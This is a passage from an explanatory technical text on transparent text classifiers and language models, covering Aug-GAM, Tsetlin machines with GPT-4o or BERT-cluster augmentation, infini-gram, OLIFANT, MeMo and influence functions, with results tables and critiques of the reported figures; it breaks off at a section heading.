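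Linear models are also much faster. On AG News, training and testing took under three minutes for the linear support vector machine and about 14 hours for Llama. Linear models may therefore be an easy choice for classifying specialised documents. *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025), a review of such work, cites one study that found linear models comparable to transformers, but cheaper and more interpretable. It also cites a study in which BERT beat models based on word counts, with 93.9% on IMDb.

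### Using a language model only during training

A transparent learner makes many of its mistakes because it has too little training data to learn which words have similar meanings, such as "dreary" and "dull". A language model has already learned this from its own training data. Several methods therefore use a language model to train a transparent model, which then makes predictions without it.

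Singh and colleagues propose two such methods. Aug-GAM is a linear model whose weights come from BERT. The software gives BERT each word or short phrase separately and gets back an embedding φ, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It adds up the embeddings of all the phrases in a text and learns a single list of weights w that predicts the label:

score = β + w · Σ φ(xᵢ)

Because the embeddings are added, each phrase has a fixed coefficient, w · φ(xᵢ). For example, if the embedding of "not good" is (−0.8, 0.9) and w is (1.5, −0.5), the phrase's coefficient is 1.5 × (−0.8) − 0.5 × 0.9 = −1.65. After training, the software stores these coefficients in a dictionary and no longer needs BERT. It classifies a text by looking up its phrases and adding their coefficients.

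Using BERT embeddings also solves the problem of rare phrases, since BERT can embed a phrase that never occurred in the training data. Singh and colleagues trained a model on words and two-word phrases and used it to calculate coefficients for three-word phrases such as "not very amusing". The coefficients had a rank correlation of 0.71 with people's ratings of the same phrases, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary linear model trained on three-word phrases.

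| Dataset | Linear model on phrase counts | Aug-GAM | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in financial news | 85.0% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 75.0% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 82.8% | 86.9% | 92.4% |
| Emotions in tweets | 89.0% | 89.5% | 93.6% |

Aug-GAM closes roughly half the gap to BERT on the first three datasets and hardly any of it on the tweets. The improvement comes mainly from phrases. When Singh and colleagues used BERT's embeddings for single words only, accuracy on SST2 was 81.7%, worse than with plain counts. Embeddings from a BERT model fine-tuned on the task also worked considerably better than those from one without fine-tuning.

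Singh and colleagues also combined the two models, using Aug-GAM for the half of the texts it was most confident about and BERT for the rest. Average accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than with BERT alone. A company could therefore have exact explanations for half its decisions with almost no loss of accuracy, but it would have no such explanations for the other half, which are the hardest cases.

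Their other method, Aug-Tree, improves a decision tree. An ordinary tree might test whether a review contains "dull". Aug-Tree uses GPT-3 to generate 100 similar phrases and removes any that make the test worse at separating the classes in the training data. The test then checks for "dull" or any of the remaining phrases, such as "dreary" or "lifeless". Three doctoral students rated how well such lists matched the original phrase. The average ratings were between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5, compared with 1.3 for lists paired with phrases at random. The trees were less accurate than Aug-GAM, but they store far fewer phrases.

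### Examples written by GPT-4o

*LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines*, from April 2026, applies the idea to Tsetlin machines:

1. GPT-4o lists specific reasons why a text might belong to each class, such as "positive due to plot".
2. For each reason it writes 200 sentences. The first 50 are short and typical, the next 50 vary the structure, and the last 100 use a wider vocabulary.
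3. A first Tsetlin machine learns to recognise each reason from these sentences, using 150 clauses per reason and no NOT.
4. The software selects the words that this machine includes most firmly. For "positive due to plot" they include "story", "engaging" and "twist".
5. Whenever the first machine detects a reason in a real text, the software adds that reason's words to the text.
6. A second, ordinary Tsetlin machine learns to classify the extended texts.

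GPT-4o plays no part once training is over. The two Tsetlin machines classify new texts by themselves.

| Dataset | Ordinary Tsetlin machine | With GPT-4o's examples | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 88.34% | 93.10% | 94.75% |
| R8 | 96.16% | 97.88% | 97.49% |
| R52 | 84.62% | 94.45% | 94.26% |
| IMDb | 90.62% | 92.10% | 93.46% |
| SST2 | 75.61% | 85.24% | 94.00% |
| Cancer research abstracts | 77.42% | 81.90% | 82.90% |

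The paper describes this accuracy as comparable to BERT's, which is fair for five of the six datasets. On SST2, the machine still makes about two and a half times as many mistakes as BERT. The added words can indicate that "twisted" suggests a plot, but not which word a "not" refers to.

The figures for the other models come from earlier publications, so the training conditions may have differed. The researchers didn't run full ablations, which remove or change one part of a method at a time, so nobody knows how much of the improvement comes from GPT-4o's sentences rather than from other choices. At 150 clauses per reason, the first machine would need 1,500 clauses for ten reasons, and the paper doesn't give the size of the second.

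### Clusters from BERT

*Clusters are All You Need* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, June 2026) replaced GPT-4o's reasons with groups of similar texts. BERT turns each unlabelled news article into an embedding, and a standard algorithm sorts the articles into 200 clusters. A Tsetlin machine without NOT then learns which words are typical of each cluster, such as "basketball", "olympic" and "team". The software adds these words to the labelled texts in the same cluster and trains an ordinary Tsetlin machine on the expanded texts.

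| Dataset | Ordinary Tsetlin machine | With clusters from BERT-large | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 88.34% | 94.80% | 95.71% |
| New York Times topics | 88.50% | 93.72% | 94.82% |
| DBpedia | 98.20% | 99.10% | 99.38% |
| R8 | 96.16% | 97.92% | 98.28% |
| R52 | 84.62% | 95.27% | 94.32% |

The method is within about one point of BERT-large on four datasets and beats it on the fifth. But all five are topic datasets, on which simple models already do well, and none tests sentiment. The reported uncertainty is ±0.64 on every dataset, which would be very unlikely if it had been measured separately for each.

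In an ablation by Gao, Yadav and colleagues, accuracy on AG News was 92.5% with 50 clusters, 94.8% with 200 and 90.8% with 500. Large clusters mix different subjects, while very small ones split a subject into pieces that are hard to learn. They used 200 because it gave the best results on the same datasets they report results for, so their main figures may be slightly optimistic.

The model's size is unclear. The paper reports 2,000 clauses, "1000 per cluster", but 1,000 clauses for each of 200 clusters would make 200,000.

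### Whether these models are still transparent

Singh and colleagues say that leaving the language model out of predictions allows "complete transparency", and they have a strong case for Aug-GAM, because the dictionary of phrases and coefficients is the whole model. If the coefficient of "not good" is −1.65, the phrase lowers the score by exactly that amount, and changing the coefficient changes the output. People also accept rules without knowing their full history. A doctor can't say exactly how she learned to associate certain symptoms with an allergy, but a checklist of those symptoms is still easy to follow and correct.

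But an owner may need to justify a rule as well as follow it. In an ordinary linear model, the weight on "dull" comes from labelled reviews that contain the word, and the owner can look them up. Aug-GAM's coefficient for a phrase that isn't in the training data comes only from BERT, and the owner can't say why it is −1.65 rather than −0.5. Aug-Tree has a similar problem. It checks GPT-3's suggestions against the training data, but a phrase that never occurs there can't make a test worse, so it passes automatically. If GPT-3 has wrongly treated two phrases as similar, the mistake will stay in the tree until someone notices it.

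In Lipton's terms, these models are still decomposable but have lost some algorithmic transparency. That loss seems acceptable when people can read the finished lists and remove bad entries, but less so when there are too many entries to read, as with Aug-GAM, which has over 100,000 coefficients for three-word phrases on SST2 alone.

Another difficulty with the Tsetlin methods is that their clauses can match words that aren't in the text. In an example from the GPT-4o paper, the ordinary machine misclassified the review "A crazy ride with a twisted ending" after discarding "crazy" and "twisted" as too rare. In the new method, the first machine detected "positive due to plot", so the software added "plot", "twist", "engaging" and other words. The second machine then correctly classified the review as positive because the clause "plot AND twist AND ending" matched, although the reviewer never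 wrote "plot" or "twist". That clause accurately explains only the last step, after the first machine had already detected a reason for the review to be positive. A full explanation must also include the clauses that detected that reason. People can read those too, so the method is still transparent, but the explanation is longer and less direct than the final clause suggests.

Another example in the paper is the sentence "There was no evidence of immunosuppression." The software adds the words "immune", "suppression" and "evasion", and a clause that contains the first two links the sentence to how cancers evade the immune system. The paper counts this as a correction, and the topic may well be right, but the clause would also match if the sentence had reported strong evidence of immunosuppression. A doctor who read the clause could see that it doesn't account for "no".

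Clustering with BERT may not meet even the basic condition that predictions are made without the language model. BERT, or a similar program, assigns the labelled texts to clusters before the final training, but Gao, Yadav and colleagues don't explain how a new text is assigned to one. If BERT has to do this, a black box determines some of the words that the clauses use. A user could see that "olympic" had helped to classify an article as sport, but if the word wasn't in the article, nobody could fully explain why BERT had added it.

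## Predicting and writing text without a neural network

Unlike a classifier, a model that writes text must choose each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and each choice affects later ones. Among transparent learners, n-gram and nearest-neighbour models can do this, and researchers have recently revived both with far more text than earlier versions could use.

### Counting and backing off

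An n-gram model estimates the probability that token w follows a context c as

P(w | c) = count(c followed by w) / count(c)

where c is the last n − 1 tokens. A 5-gram model therefore uses a context of four tokens. Suppose the text so far ends in "sat on the old", and the training text contains these invented counts:

| Context | Occurrences | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| sat on the old | 0 | |
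| on the old | 4 | road 2, bridge 1, chair 1 |
| the old | 50 | man 20, house 12, sofa 1, other words 17 |

The training text never contains "sat on the old", so the formula would divide by zero. The model therefore drops the first word and uses "on the old" instead. This is called backing off. It gives "road" a probability of 50%, and "bridge" and "chair" 25% each.

"Sofa" never came after "on the old", so its probability is zero. If the next word is "sofa", the model's perplexity for the whole text becomes infinite. Traditional models avoid this by backing off again, for that word alone, to "the old", after which "sofa" has a probability of 1/50, or 2%. But backing off would also give "man" 40% and "house" 24%, and the probabilities would add up to far more than 100%. Designers correct this with smoothing, which lowers the probabilities from the longer context.

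A longer context carries more information, but D'Angelo and colleagues point out that exact matches for long contexts are too rare to support reliable predictions. The tables of counts also become enormous. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) calculate that a 5-gram table for 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes. Most earlier n-gram models therefore used no more than four tokens of context.

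### Infini-gram

Liu and colleagues removed the limit on context length. Their model finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs anywhere in the training data and counts what came next in those places. In the example, that ending is "on the old". The model doesn't back off again for "sofa", so its probability stays at zero. Because the model uses the same context for every candidate, the probabilities add up to 100% without correction.

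Instead of a table of counts, infini-gram uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For "the cat saw the dog", the order is:

1. cat saw the dog (position 2)
2. dog (position 5)
3. saw the dog (position 3)
4. the cat saw the dog (position 1)
5. the dog (position 4)

Both occurrences of "the" are now next to each other. To count a phrase of any length, the software finds the first and last entries that begin with it by repeatedly halving the list. With 1.4 trillion tokens, each search takes about 40 halvings. The array stores positions rather than copies of the text, so the index needs only 7 bytes per token. Liu and colleagues built the index for 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one machine with 128 processors, and indexed 5 trillion tokens in all. Counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

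To test the model's accuracy, they gave it 360 billion tokens of training data, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts, since the model could otherwise have copied the answers. A prediction counted as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above 50%. Infini-gram predicted 47% of the tokens correctly, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model trained on the same data. Its score falls between those of the people and GPT-3 in Shlegeris and colleagues' guessing game, although the texts and the scoring were different.

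Much of the improvement comes from long matches. When at least 15 tokens of context matched the training data, infini-gram was right more than 75% of the time. But half of the matches were no longer than about six tokens. The model was good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases such as "born in", and names such as "Trinity College". It was worse at predicting the first token of a name, which often depends on knowing a fact.

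The passages that contain the longest match, and the tokens that followed it, fully explain each infini-gram prediction. Researchers also use infini-gram to study transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes OLMoTrace, a tool that finds the longest word-for-word matches between a language model's output and its training data. A match shows that the phrase was in the transformer's training data, but the transformer might have written it even if it had not been there. Infini-gram's predictions, by contrast, come only from the matching passages.

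Liu and colleagues also combined infini-gram with transformers by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. This lowered perplexity from 22.9 to 13.6 for the smallest GPT-2 and from 4.65 to 3.95 for the largest Llama 2. The two kinds of model make different mistakes. Even where Llama 2 gave the actual next token a very low probability, infini-gram predicted it correctly more than 20% of the time.

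The combined model is only partly transparent. Suppose infini-gram has a weight of 0.3 and gives a token a probability of 100%, while the transformer gives it 20%. The combined probability is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%. About two-thirds of that comes from passages a person can look up, and the rest comes from the transformer.

Lower perplexity doesn't guarantee better writing. In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues found that adding infini-gram to a neural language model could make generated text worse, because infini-gram sometimes predicts completely irrelevant tokens. When a model generates text, each mistake becomes part of the context for its next prediction, so one irrelevant token can take the rest of the text off topic. They conclude that the combination isn't ready to replace neural language models.

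### Matching within the prompt

Infini-gram searches only its training data, so it can't use anything new in the text it is continuing. Suppose a story introduces Ines, the mayor of an imaginary town called Velmora. A reader who later sees "the mayor of Velmora," expects "Ines" to follow. If the training data don't contain the town's name, infini-gram can match only the comma and perhaps the last few letters before it.

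*Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2025) adds a second search, through the prompt itself. The search is a hand-designed version of the induction heads in transformers, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the same tokens. It looks for both exact matches and similar passages, such as "Velmora's mayor" for "the mayor of Velmora". A user can see which earlier passage led to a prediction.

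The explanation is less complete for similar passages than for exact matches, because a small transformer trained to imitate larger models measures the similarity. A user can't fully check why it rated one passage as closer than another. The method is also weak at deeper reasoning. It can repeat the mayor's name, but if the story says that Ines is two years older than her brother, who is 40, it has no passage to copy her age from.

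### OLIFANT's stored examples

*Memory-based Language Models* (Van den Bosch, Risco Patón and colleagues, 2025) describes OLIFANT, a nearest-neighbour model that uses no neural network. It stores its whole training text as examples, each consisting of four tokens of context and the token that came next.

OLIFANT stores the examples in a prefix trie, a tree that branches on the last token of the context, then on the token before it, and so on. Contexts with the same ending share a branch, and each node records how often each token came next. Training means reading the text once and adding it to the tree. A developer can add more text later without retraining from scratch.

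To continue a new text, OLIFANT looks for the stored contexts closest to its last four tokens. The distance between a new context X and a stored context Y is

Δ(X, Y) = Σ wᵢ δ(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where δ is 0 if both contexts have the same token at position i and 1 if they don't. The weight wᵢ measures how much position i helps to predict the next token:

wᵢ = [H(C) − Σ P(v) H(C | v)] / Sᵢ

H(C) is the uncertainty about the next token, in bits. The sum is the average uncertainty that remains after learning which token v is at position i, and Sᵢ is the uncertainty about the token at that position. For example, if knowing the last token reduces the uncertainty from 10 bits to 6, and Sᵢ is 10 bits, the weight is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4.

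Suppose the four weights, from the most distant token to the nearest, are 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The new context is "the boat sailed slowly", and the training text contains three similar ones:

| Stored context | Next token | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| a boat sailed slowly | away | 0.05 |
| the ship sailed slowly | past | 0.10 |
| the boat sailed quickly | home | 0.40 |

Each stored context differs from the new one in a single word, but the first is closest because the word that differs is furthest from the one OLIFANT has to predict. OLIFANT therefore predicts "away". If several contexts tie for the shortest distance, it adds up their counts. The formula doesn't account for meaning, so "ship" is as different from "boat" as "tax" is.

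### Three ways to search

Comparing a new context with every example would be too slow, so van den Bosch and colleagues tested three ways of searching the tree. IB1-IG finds the true nearest neighbours but may have to follow many branches. TRIBL2 follows a single branch for as long as the tokens match, then compares only the examples below that point, so it can miss a close neighbour that differs in the last token.

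IGTree also follows a single branch but returns the counts at the last node that matches. It saves space by deleting nodes that predict the same token as the node above them. If "away" is the most common word after both "sailed slowly" and "boat sailed slowly", IGTree deletes the node for the longer context. This makes its tree 90% to 95% smaller, but it also removes the record of individual examples that those nodes contained.

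| Variant | Tokens per second | What it can show for a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| IB1-IG | about 1 | the nearest stored examples |
| TRIBL2 | 118 | the nearest stored examples |
| IGTree | 739 | only the counts and how many tokens matched |

The speeds are for models trained on 100 million tokens. All three were about equally accurate, so a developer might well prefer IGTree. But IGTree cannot show its neighbours, which were the main reason for calling the method explainable. A user can still see that "away" was the most common continuation, but not the sentences in which it occurred.

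### Accuracy with more training text

Van den Bosch and colleagues trained OLIFANT on up to about five billion tokens of educational web pages and tested it on 512,660 tokens from the same collection. They fitted one line to all the results for TRIBL2 and another to the five results for a billion tokens or more, where accuracy seemed to rise faster. The table shows the accuracy each line gives. The figures for a trillion tokens are extrapolations.

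| Training tokens | Line through all results | Line from one billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 18.6% | |
| 100 million | 22.7% | |
| 1 billion | 26.8% | 25.9% |
| 5 billion | 29.7% | 31.0% |
| 1 trillion | 39.2% | 47.7% |

Ten times as much text adds 4.1 percentage points on the first line and 7.3 on the second. Van den Bosch and colleagues don't know why the curve becomes steeper. The higher estimate also extrapolates from a roughly fivefold range of training text to an amount about 200 times larger, so it is little more than a guess.

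Infini-gram's results are another reason for caution, because they suggest that a model with only four tokens of context will level off sooner than OLIFANT's steeper line implies. The 5-gram model that Liu and colleagues tested has the same context length and scored only 29% with 360 billion tokens, while the line would give about 44% for that amount of text. Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap, since they used different texts, Liu and colleagues' scoring was stricter, and OLIFANT can skip a token that doesn't match.

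Testing the estimate directly would require more memory than van den Bosch and colleagues had available. OLIFANT uses 40 bytes for each node, and a tree for two billion tokens has about 1.25 nodes per token. At that rate, a trillion tokens would need about 50 terabytes, while the largest machines available to them had 8 terabytes.

OLIFANT's best results only approach those of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to attention, which lets GPT-2 use up to 1,024 tokens of context. *WOPR*, the web page for the earlier word predictor that OLIFANT grew out of, describes attention as "arguably the killer feature" of transformers.

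A longer context does little to improve OLIFANT itself. With only the last token as context, accuracy levelled off at about 16%, and contexts of three, four and five tokens gave nearly the same results. Van den Bosch and colleagues tried contexts of up to 16 tokens and found only small improvements. A longer context seldom matches anything exactly, and the model's distance formula cannot use it any other way.

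Four tokens of context aren't enough to reliably recall even a stored text. When van den Bosch and colleagues tested TRIBL2 on text it had stored, it predicted 96% of the tokens correctly if it had stored nothing else. Accuracy fell to 83% when the same text was part of a training set of 100 million tokens, because the same four tokens were more often followed by a different token in other passages.

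### Emissions

OLIFANT's clearest advantage is its low energy use. Van den Bosch and colleagues measured the electricity each model used to process the test text on ordinary processors and converted it to carbon dioxide emissions.

| Model | Milligrams of CO₂ per token |
|---|---|
| IGTree (500 million training tokens) | 0.026 |
| TRIBL2 (500 million training tokens) | 0.128 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) | 3.155 |
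| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion weights) | 5.221 |

GPT-2 XL's emissions were about 25 times those of TRIBL2 and 120 times those of IGTree. Part of the difference comes from the hardware. The smallest GPT-2 used only about a third as much electricity when it ran on a graphics chip, as such models normally do.

Training also takes little energy. Van den Bosch and colleagues estimate that training OLIFANT on 350 billion tokens would emit about 49 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Training BLOOM, a transformer with 176 billion weights, on the same number of tokens emitted about 24.7 tonnes, or about 500 times as much. But BLOOM is far more capable, so the comparison does not show how their emissions would differ at equal performance.

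### The prediction after "membrane was synthesized"

In one of the paper's examples of OLIFANT's explanations, the test text reads "membrane was synthesized" and the next word is "through". The context has four tokens because "synthesized" is two tokens, "synthes" and "ized".

TRIBL2 found 20 nearest neighbours, all at the same distance. Each matched the last two tokens and differed in the first two. The next word was "by" far more often than any other word, so OLIFANT predicted it. None of the 20 continued with "through", so its probability was zero.

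The explanation is completely faithful and makes the cause of the mistake easy to see. The two matching tokens form a single word, so OLIFANT had in effect looked up what usually comes after "synthesized". The word "membrane" did not affect the prediction, and a biologist would recognise at once that the model had not used the subject of the sentence.

A developer could also work out how to correct the mistake, perhaps by adding a few texts about how cells make membranes to provide closer neighbours. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest storing an identifier with each example so that a user could trace a prediction to the documents behind it. This explanation is more definite than most explanations of a transformer's output, but the 20 examples also show how little information the model used.

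### Why the low perplexity misleads

In a chart in the same paper, TRIBL2 and IB1-IG have considerably lower perplexity than GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Lower perplexity normally means better text prediction, but the calculation leaves out every token that a model gave zero probability.

Perplexity can be misleading if the calculation skips tokens to which a model gave zero probability. For example, in a text of four tokens, one model might give the first two a probability of 50% each and the other two zero, while another gives all four 25%. The second model's perplexity is 4. The first model's is infinite if the calculation includes the zeros but 2 if it skips them, which makes the first model look better even though it ruled out half the text.

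OLIFANT gives many tokens zero probability. With 100 million tokens of training text, TRIBL2 gave some probability to only 41.9% of the actual next tokens, and IGTree to 49.6%. With 5.5 billion tokens, the figure rose to 63%, compared with 100% for GPT-2. TRIBL2 has a median of only six candidates to choose from.

Van den Bosch and colleagues disclose all this, but their perplexity figures still can't support a comparison with GPT-2. The proportion of tokens to which OLIFANT assigns zero probability matters more. If each token independently had a 63% chance of being among the candidates, OLIFANT could produce only about one in 10,000 of the 20-token sentences that people write. In practice the chances aren't independent, because stock phrases are easier than unusual ones, but OLIFANT would still be unable to produce most original sentences.

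Smoothing would remove the zeros, as it does in n-gram models, and allow a fair comparison. Another option is to include more distant neighbours, which would add candidates. In early experiments, this slightly improved TRIBL2's results.

### Neural networks as a measure of similarity

One weakness of OLIFANT is that it can't tell that "boat" and "ship" are related. A kNN-LM, which *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) introduced, solves this by letting a neural language model measure the similarity. It stores the vector that the network calculates for every context in the training text, together with the token that came next. For a new text, it finds the stored contexts with the closest vectors. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2021) explains how it then combines their next tokens with the network's own prediction:

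P(w) = λ P_kNN(w) + (1 − λ) P_network(w)

where λ sets the influence of the neighbours. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, storing 100 million tokens can take 200 gigabytes, or about 2,000 bytes per token, compared with infini-gram's 7. Searching so many vectors exactly would be slow, so the software finds only approximate neighbours. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that this even gives better results than an exact search.

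A user can read the neighbours that a kNN-LM retrieves, as in OLIFANT, but can't easily check the distances used to choose them. If the system retrieves a sentence about a ferry to continue one about a loan, the only explanation is that the network gave them similar vectors. The network also contributes directly to every prediction, so a kNN-LM adds readable evidence but still depends on a black box.

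Exact matching can compete with this method when there is enough text. In tests by Liu and colleagues on Wikipedia articles, one transformer had a perplexity of 20.0. Adding a kNN-LM lowered it to 14.5, and adding infini-gram instead lowered it to 11.8. But infini-gram had at least 300 times as much stored text, so the result doesn't show that exact matching is better for a given amount of data.

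OLIFANT may also be able to measure similarity without a neural network. Van den Bosch and colleagues mention methods that compare tokens by the words that tend to follow them. If "boat" and "ship" have similar continuations in the training text, OLIFANT could treat them as partly matching, and anyone could check the counts. The researchers haven't yet tested these methods in OLIFANT.

### MeMo

Zanzotto, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2025), in *MeMo*, store the training text in a matrix, but without the gradual training that makes a transformer's weights so hard to interpret. They give each token a random vector. Long random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so multiplying two together gives about 1 if they belong to the same token and about 0 if they don't. A context s is a combination of its tokens' vectors, and the memory is the sum

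C = Σ s yᵀ

over every context s and the token y that followed it. To predict the next token after a new context z, the software calculates

zᵀC = Σ (z · s) y

The product z · s is about equal to the fraction of tokens that the two contexts share in the same positions.

Zanzotto and colleagues use the example of a sentence containing "in the mathematics and physics". If the new context is "in the mathematics and", all four tokens match, so "physics" gets a score of about 1. The context "in the mathematics or" matches three of the four, so "physics" gets about 0.75. This scoring resembles OLIFANT's count of matching tokens, except that every position has equal weight and every stored context contributes.

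Nobody could read the matrix directly, because each of its numbers combines all the stored contexts. But each context enters the matrix as a separate, known term, so an owner can remove a text by subtracting its terms. Removing what a transformer has learned from a particular text is much harder. A version of the matrix model with several layers links short sequences into longer ones, so it can store longer contexts.

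The experiments tested only MeMo's memory, using random sequences. The number of sequences the single-layer version could store grew in direct proportion to the size of its matrix. The three-layer version recalled more than 88% of a test with 250,000 sequences, which contained repeated phrases that made them easy to confuse. MeMo's software didn't work with the standard tests for language models, so these results don't show how well it predicts real text.

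Because its vectors are random, MeMo also cannot detect when two words have similar meanings. *TANSAR* (2026) examines what happens when this kind of memory uses vectors that reflect meaning instead. The memory can then find a fact more easily from a reworded question, but related facts interfere with one another. Deleting one fact can damage others, and it becomes harder to tell which stored fact produced an answer. In these memories, at least, improving generalisation somewhat reduces explainability.

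### Programs that decide what to count

Another approach is to learn a program that selects which earlier characters to use in predicting the next one. *Program Synthesis for Character Level Language Modeling* (Bielik, Raychev and Vechev, 2017) describes a method that first searches for such a program, written in a small language made for the purpose. It then runs the program over the training text and counts which character came next in each context.

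A sample program on Bielik and colleagues' poster first tests whether the character to the left is a space, which would mean a new word is about to begin. If it isn't, the program checks how far back the last space is. Each result leads to a different model of the next character. The program can therefore use the length of the current word, which a plain n-gram model would have to infer from every possible combination of letters.

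The search rewards programs that predict a validation text well and penalises complicated ones. According to seminar slides on the paper, the software tries every possible program part of up to five instructions and uses random or evolutionary search for longer ones. The slides list Linux kernel source code and Wikipedia text as the test data.

Bielik and colleagues report that their model was about as precise as neural networks, and that people could inspect, understand and change the program. Unlike OLIFANT, the model can combine readable rules with counts, and it can quickly add or remove training text. But they made the comparison in 2017, the year researchers introduced the transformer. Source code also suits the method particularly well because it follows strict rules, as Rudin's argument about structured data would suggest.

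### Long texts, instructions and reasoning

None of this work shows that a model without a neural network can write a long, coherent text, follow instructions in general or reason through a problem. Most of the experiments measured how well a model predicted each next token or character in text that a person had written. The context therefore stayed sensible even after a wrong guess, whereas a model that generates its own text has to continue from its wrong guesses.

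The short context seriously limits coherence. By the end of a 20-word sentence, OLIFANT no longer has access to the subject at the beginning. Infini-gram can use a longer context, but only where the new text repeats something in its training data, and original writing soon stops repeating it.

If a prompt ends with an instruction such as "Summarise this letter in two sentences", infini-gram looks for what followed those words in its corpus. It might find another person's summary, but it has no procedure for reading the letter and selecting its main points. Training on examples of instructions could teach a model the form of an answer, but the model would still need a way to use the letter in the prompt to get the content right.

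Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest adding the prompt to OLIFANT's memory with extra weight, so that recent text would influence the next prediction more than old text. They also suggest representing the wider context as a bag of words, which could keep a passage about biology on its subject. Both changes would leave the model readable. The researchers also propose testing OLIFANT on standard language-understanding tasks and connecting it to software for chat and instructions.

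As of 2026, people routinely use transformers to write long documents and working software from instructions in plain language. The strongest can also work on a task for hours and solve difficult mathematical problems.

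## What a large transparent model still explains

A transparent language model can be too large to read in full. When van den Bosch and colleagues trained OLIFANT, the nearest-neighbour model that stores its whole training text, on one billion tokens, it produced a tree of 1,428,959,863 nodes that takes up about 53 gigabytes. Each node is easy to read because it contains a token and counts of what came next, but reading them all at one node per second would take about 45 years.

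A user can still trace a single prediction, because the path from the top of the tree to any stored example has only four steps. The smaller, pruned version of the tree, IGTree, would still take between two and five years to read, and with it users can no longer see the examples behind a prediction.

People can also query a model without reading all of it. For example, software could list every context after which OLIFANT predicts "by". The table compares the explanations available from different models for four questions.

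| Question | Linear model or decision tree | OLIFANT | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which input words mattered? | exact answer from the weights or tests | exact answer from the matching tokens | estimates, which often disagree |
| Which training texts were responsible? | retraining without a text is often practical | the stored examples | rough estimates |
| What change of input would change the output? | quick to compute | quick to search, because the context is short | possible to find a change, but hard to find the smallest |
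| How will the model behave on new kinds of input? | quick to compute for some questions, hard for others | a few firm limits, otherwise testing | mostly testing |

### Which input words mattered

Even a linear classifier with 50,000 weights still gives the exact contribution of every word in a review, whereas LIME and SHAP only estimate these contributions for a transformer.

Even for a linear model, the contributions explain the score rather than the label. If the inputs are independent, computing a word's SHAP value for the score takes one subtraction and one multiplication. Computing it for the label requires considering how often the word would push the score past zero in combination with every possible set of other words. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir et al., 2025) lists computing SHAP values for the label as intractable for linear models but quick for decision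 trees.

### Estimating the influence of a training text

A training text is responsible for an output if the output would have been different without it. The direct test is to retrain the model without the text and compare the outputs. This is practical for a small linear classifier that trains in minutes, but nobody could retrain a large language model once for each of its billions of training texts.

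Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the influence of a training text z on the model's prediction of another text z′ as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. ∇L lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. If the lists for z and z′ are similar, changing the weights to predict one text better also helps with the other. H, the Hessian, describes how the average loss curves around the trained weights. In directions where it curves steeply, removing one text moves the weights less, because moving them would sharply raise the loss on the other training texts. A positive score means removing z should make the model worse at predicting z′.

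Suppose a model has one weight, the average of its training examples. If the examples are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the weight is 4. Influence functions estimate that removing the 10 would lower the weight by 1.5, but retraining without it lowers the weight by 2. With 1,000 examples, the estimate would be only 0.1% too low.

The estimate is less reliable for transformers. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss rises in every direction. Developers rarely train neural networks that far, and the loss often stays flat or falls in some directions. The usual corrections make the formula work but change what it estimates.

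H also has a row and a column for every weight. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, it would contain about 15 quadrillion numbers, so researchers have to approximate it.

Even actually retraining the model can give an unclear answer, because the result depends partly on chance and removing one text may have no effect if many others contain the same information.

### Whether influence functions find the right texts

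Sindlinger and colleagues tested three influence-function approximations on small models similar to GPT-2. They trained models with and without the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or supported a fact, and kept the cases in which only the model trained on the full data gave the right answer. They then checked whether the influence functions could find the removed sentences in a sample of about five million.

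The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. For the model trained on the most text, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring texts for sentences such as "There are few cars" contained the same pattern. For sentences such as "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, whereas a keyword search found the pattern every time. Influence functions did considerably better on this second pattern in models trained on less text. For facts learned from Wikipedia, at most 26% of the top texts mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France.

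These figures also came from a favourable setting. The researchers compared each text's influence on a correct sentence with its influence on an incorrect one, which requires already knowing the right answer.

Some of the texts that look like mistakes may really have influenced the model. A model could learn something about "The boy hurt himself" from "The boy hurt his knee". For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of one method's top texts mentioned only one part of the fact, for example Paris without France. Removing the supporting sentences lowered the model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3% on facts whose two parts appeared together at least ten times. The model may therefore learn a fact from far more texts than those that state it.

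Removing texts can also change answers to unrelated questions. A model could correctly choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic after the sentences about Warsaw were removed, because Warsaw was no longer a competing answer.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed texts from training or changed their weight. Checking the estimates by retraining takes a lot of compute. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, the retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or almost eight months on a single GPU.

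### Why a matching text is not a cause

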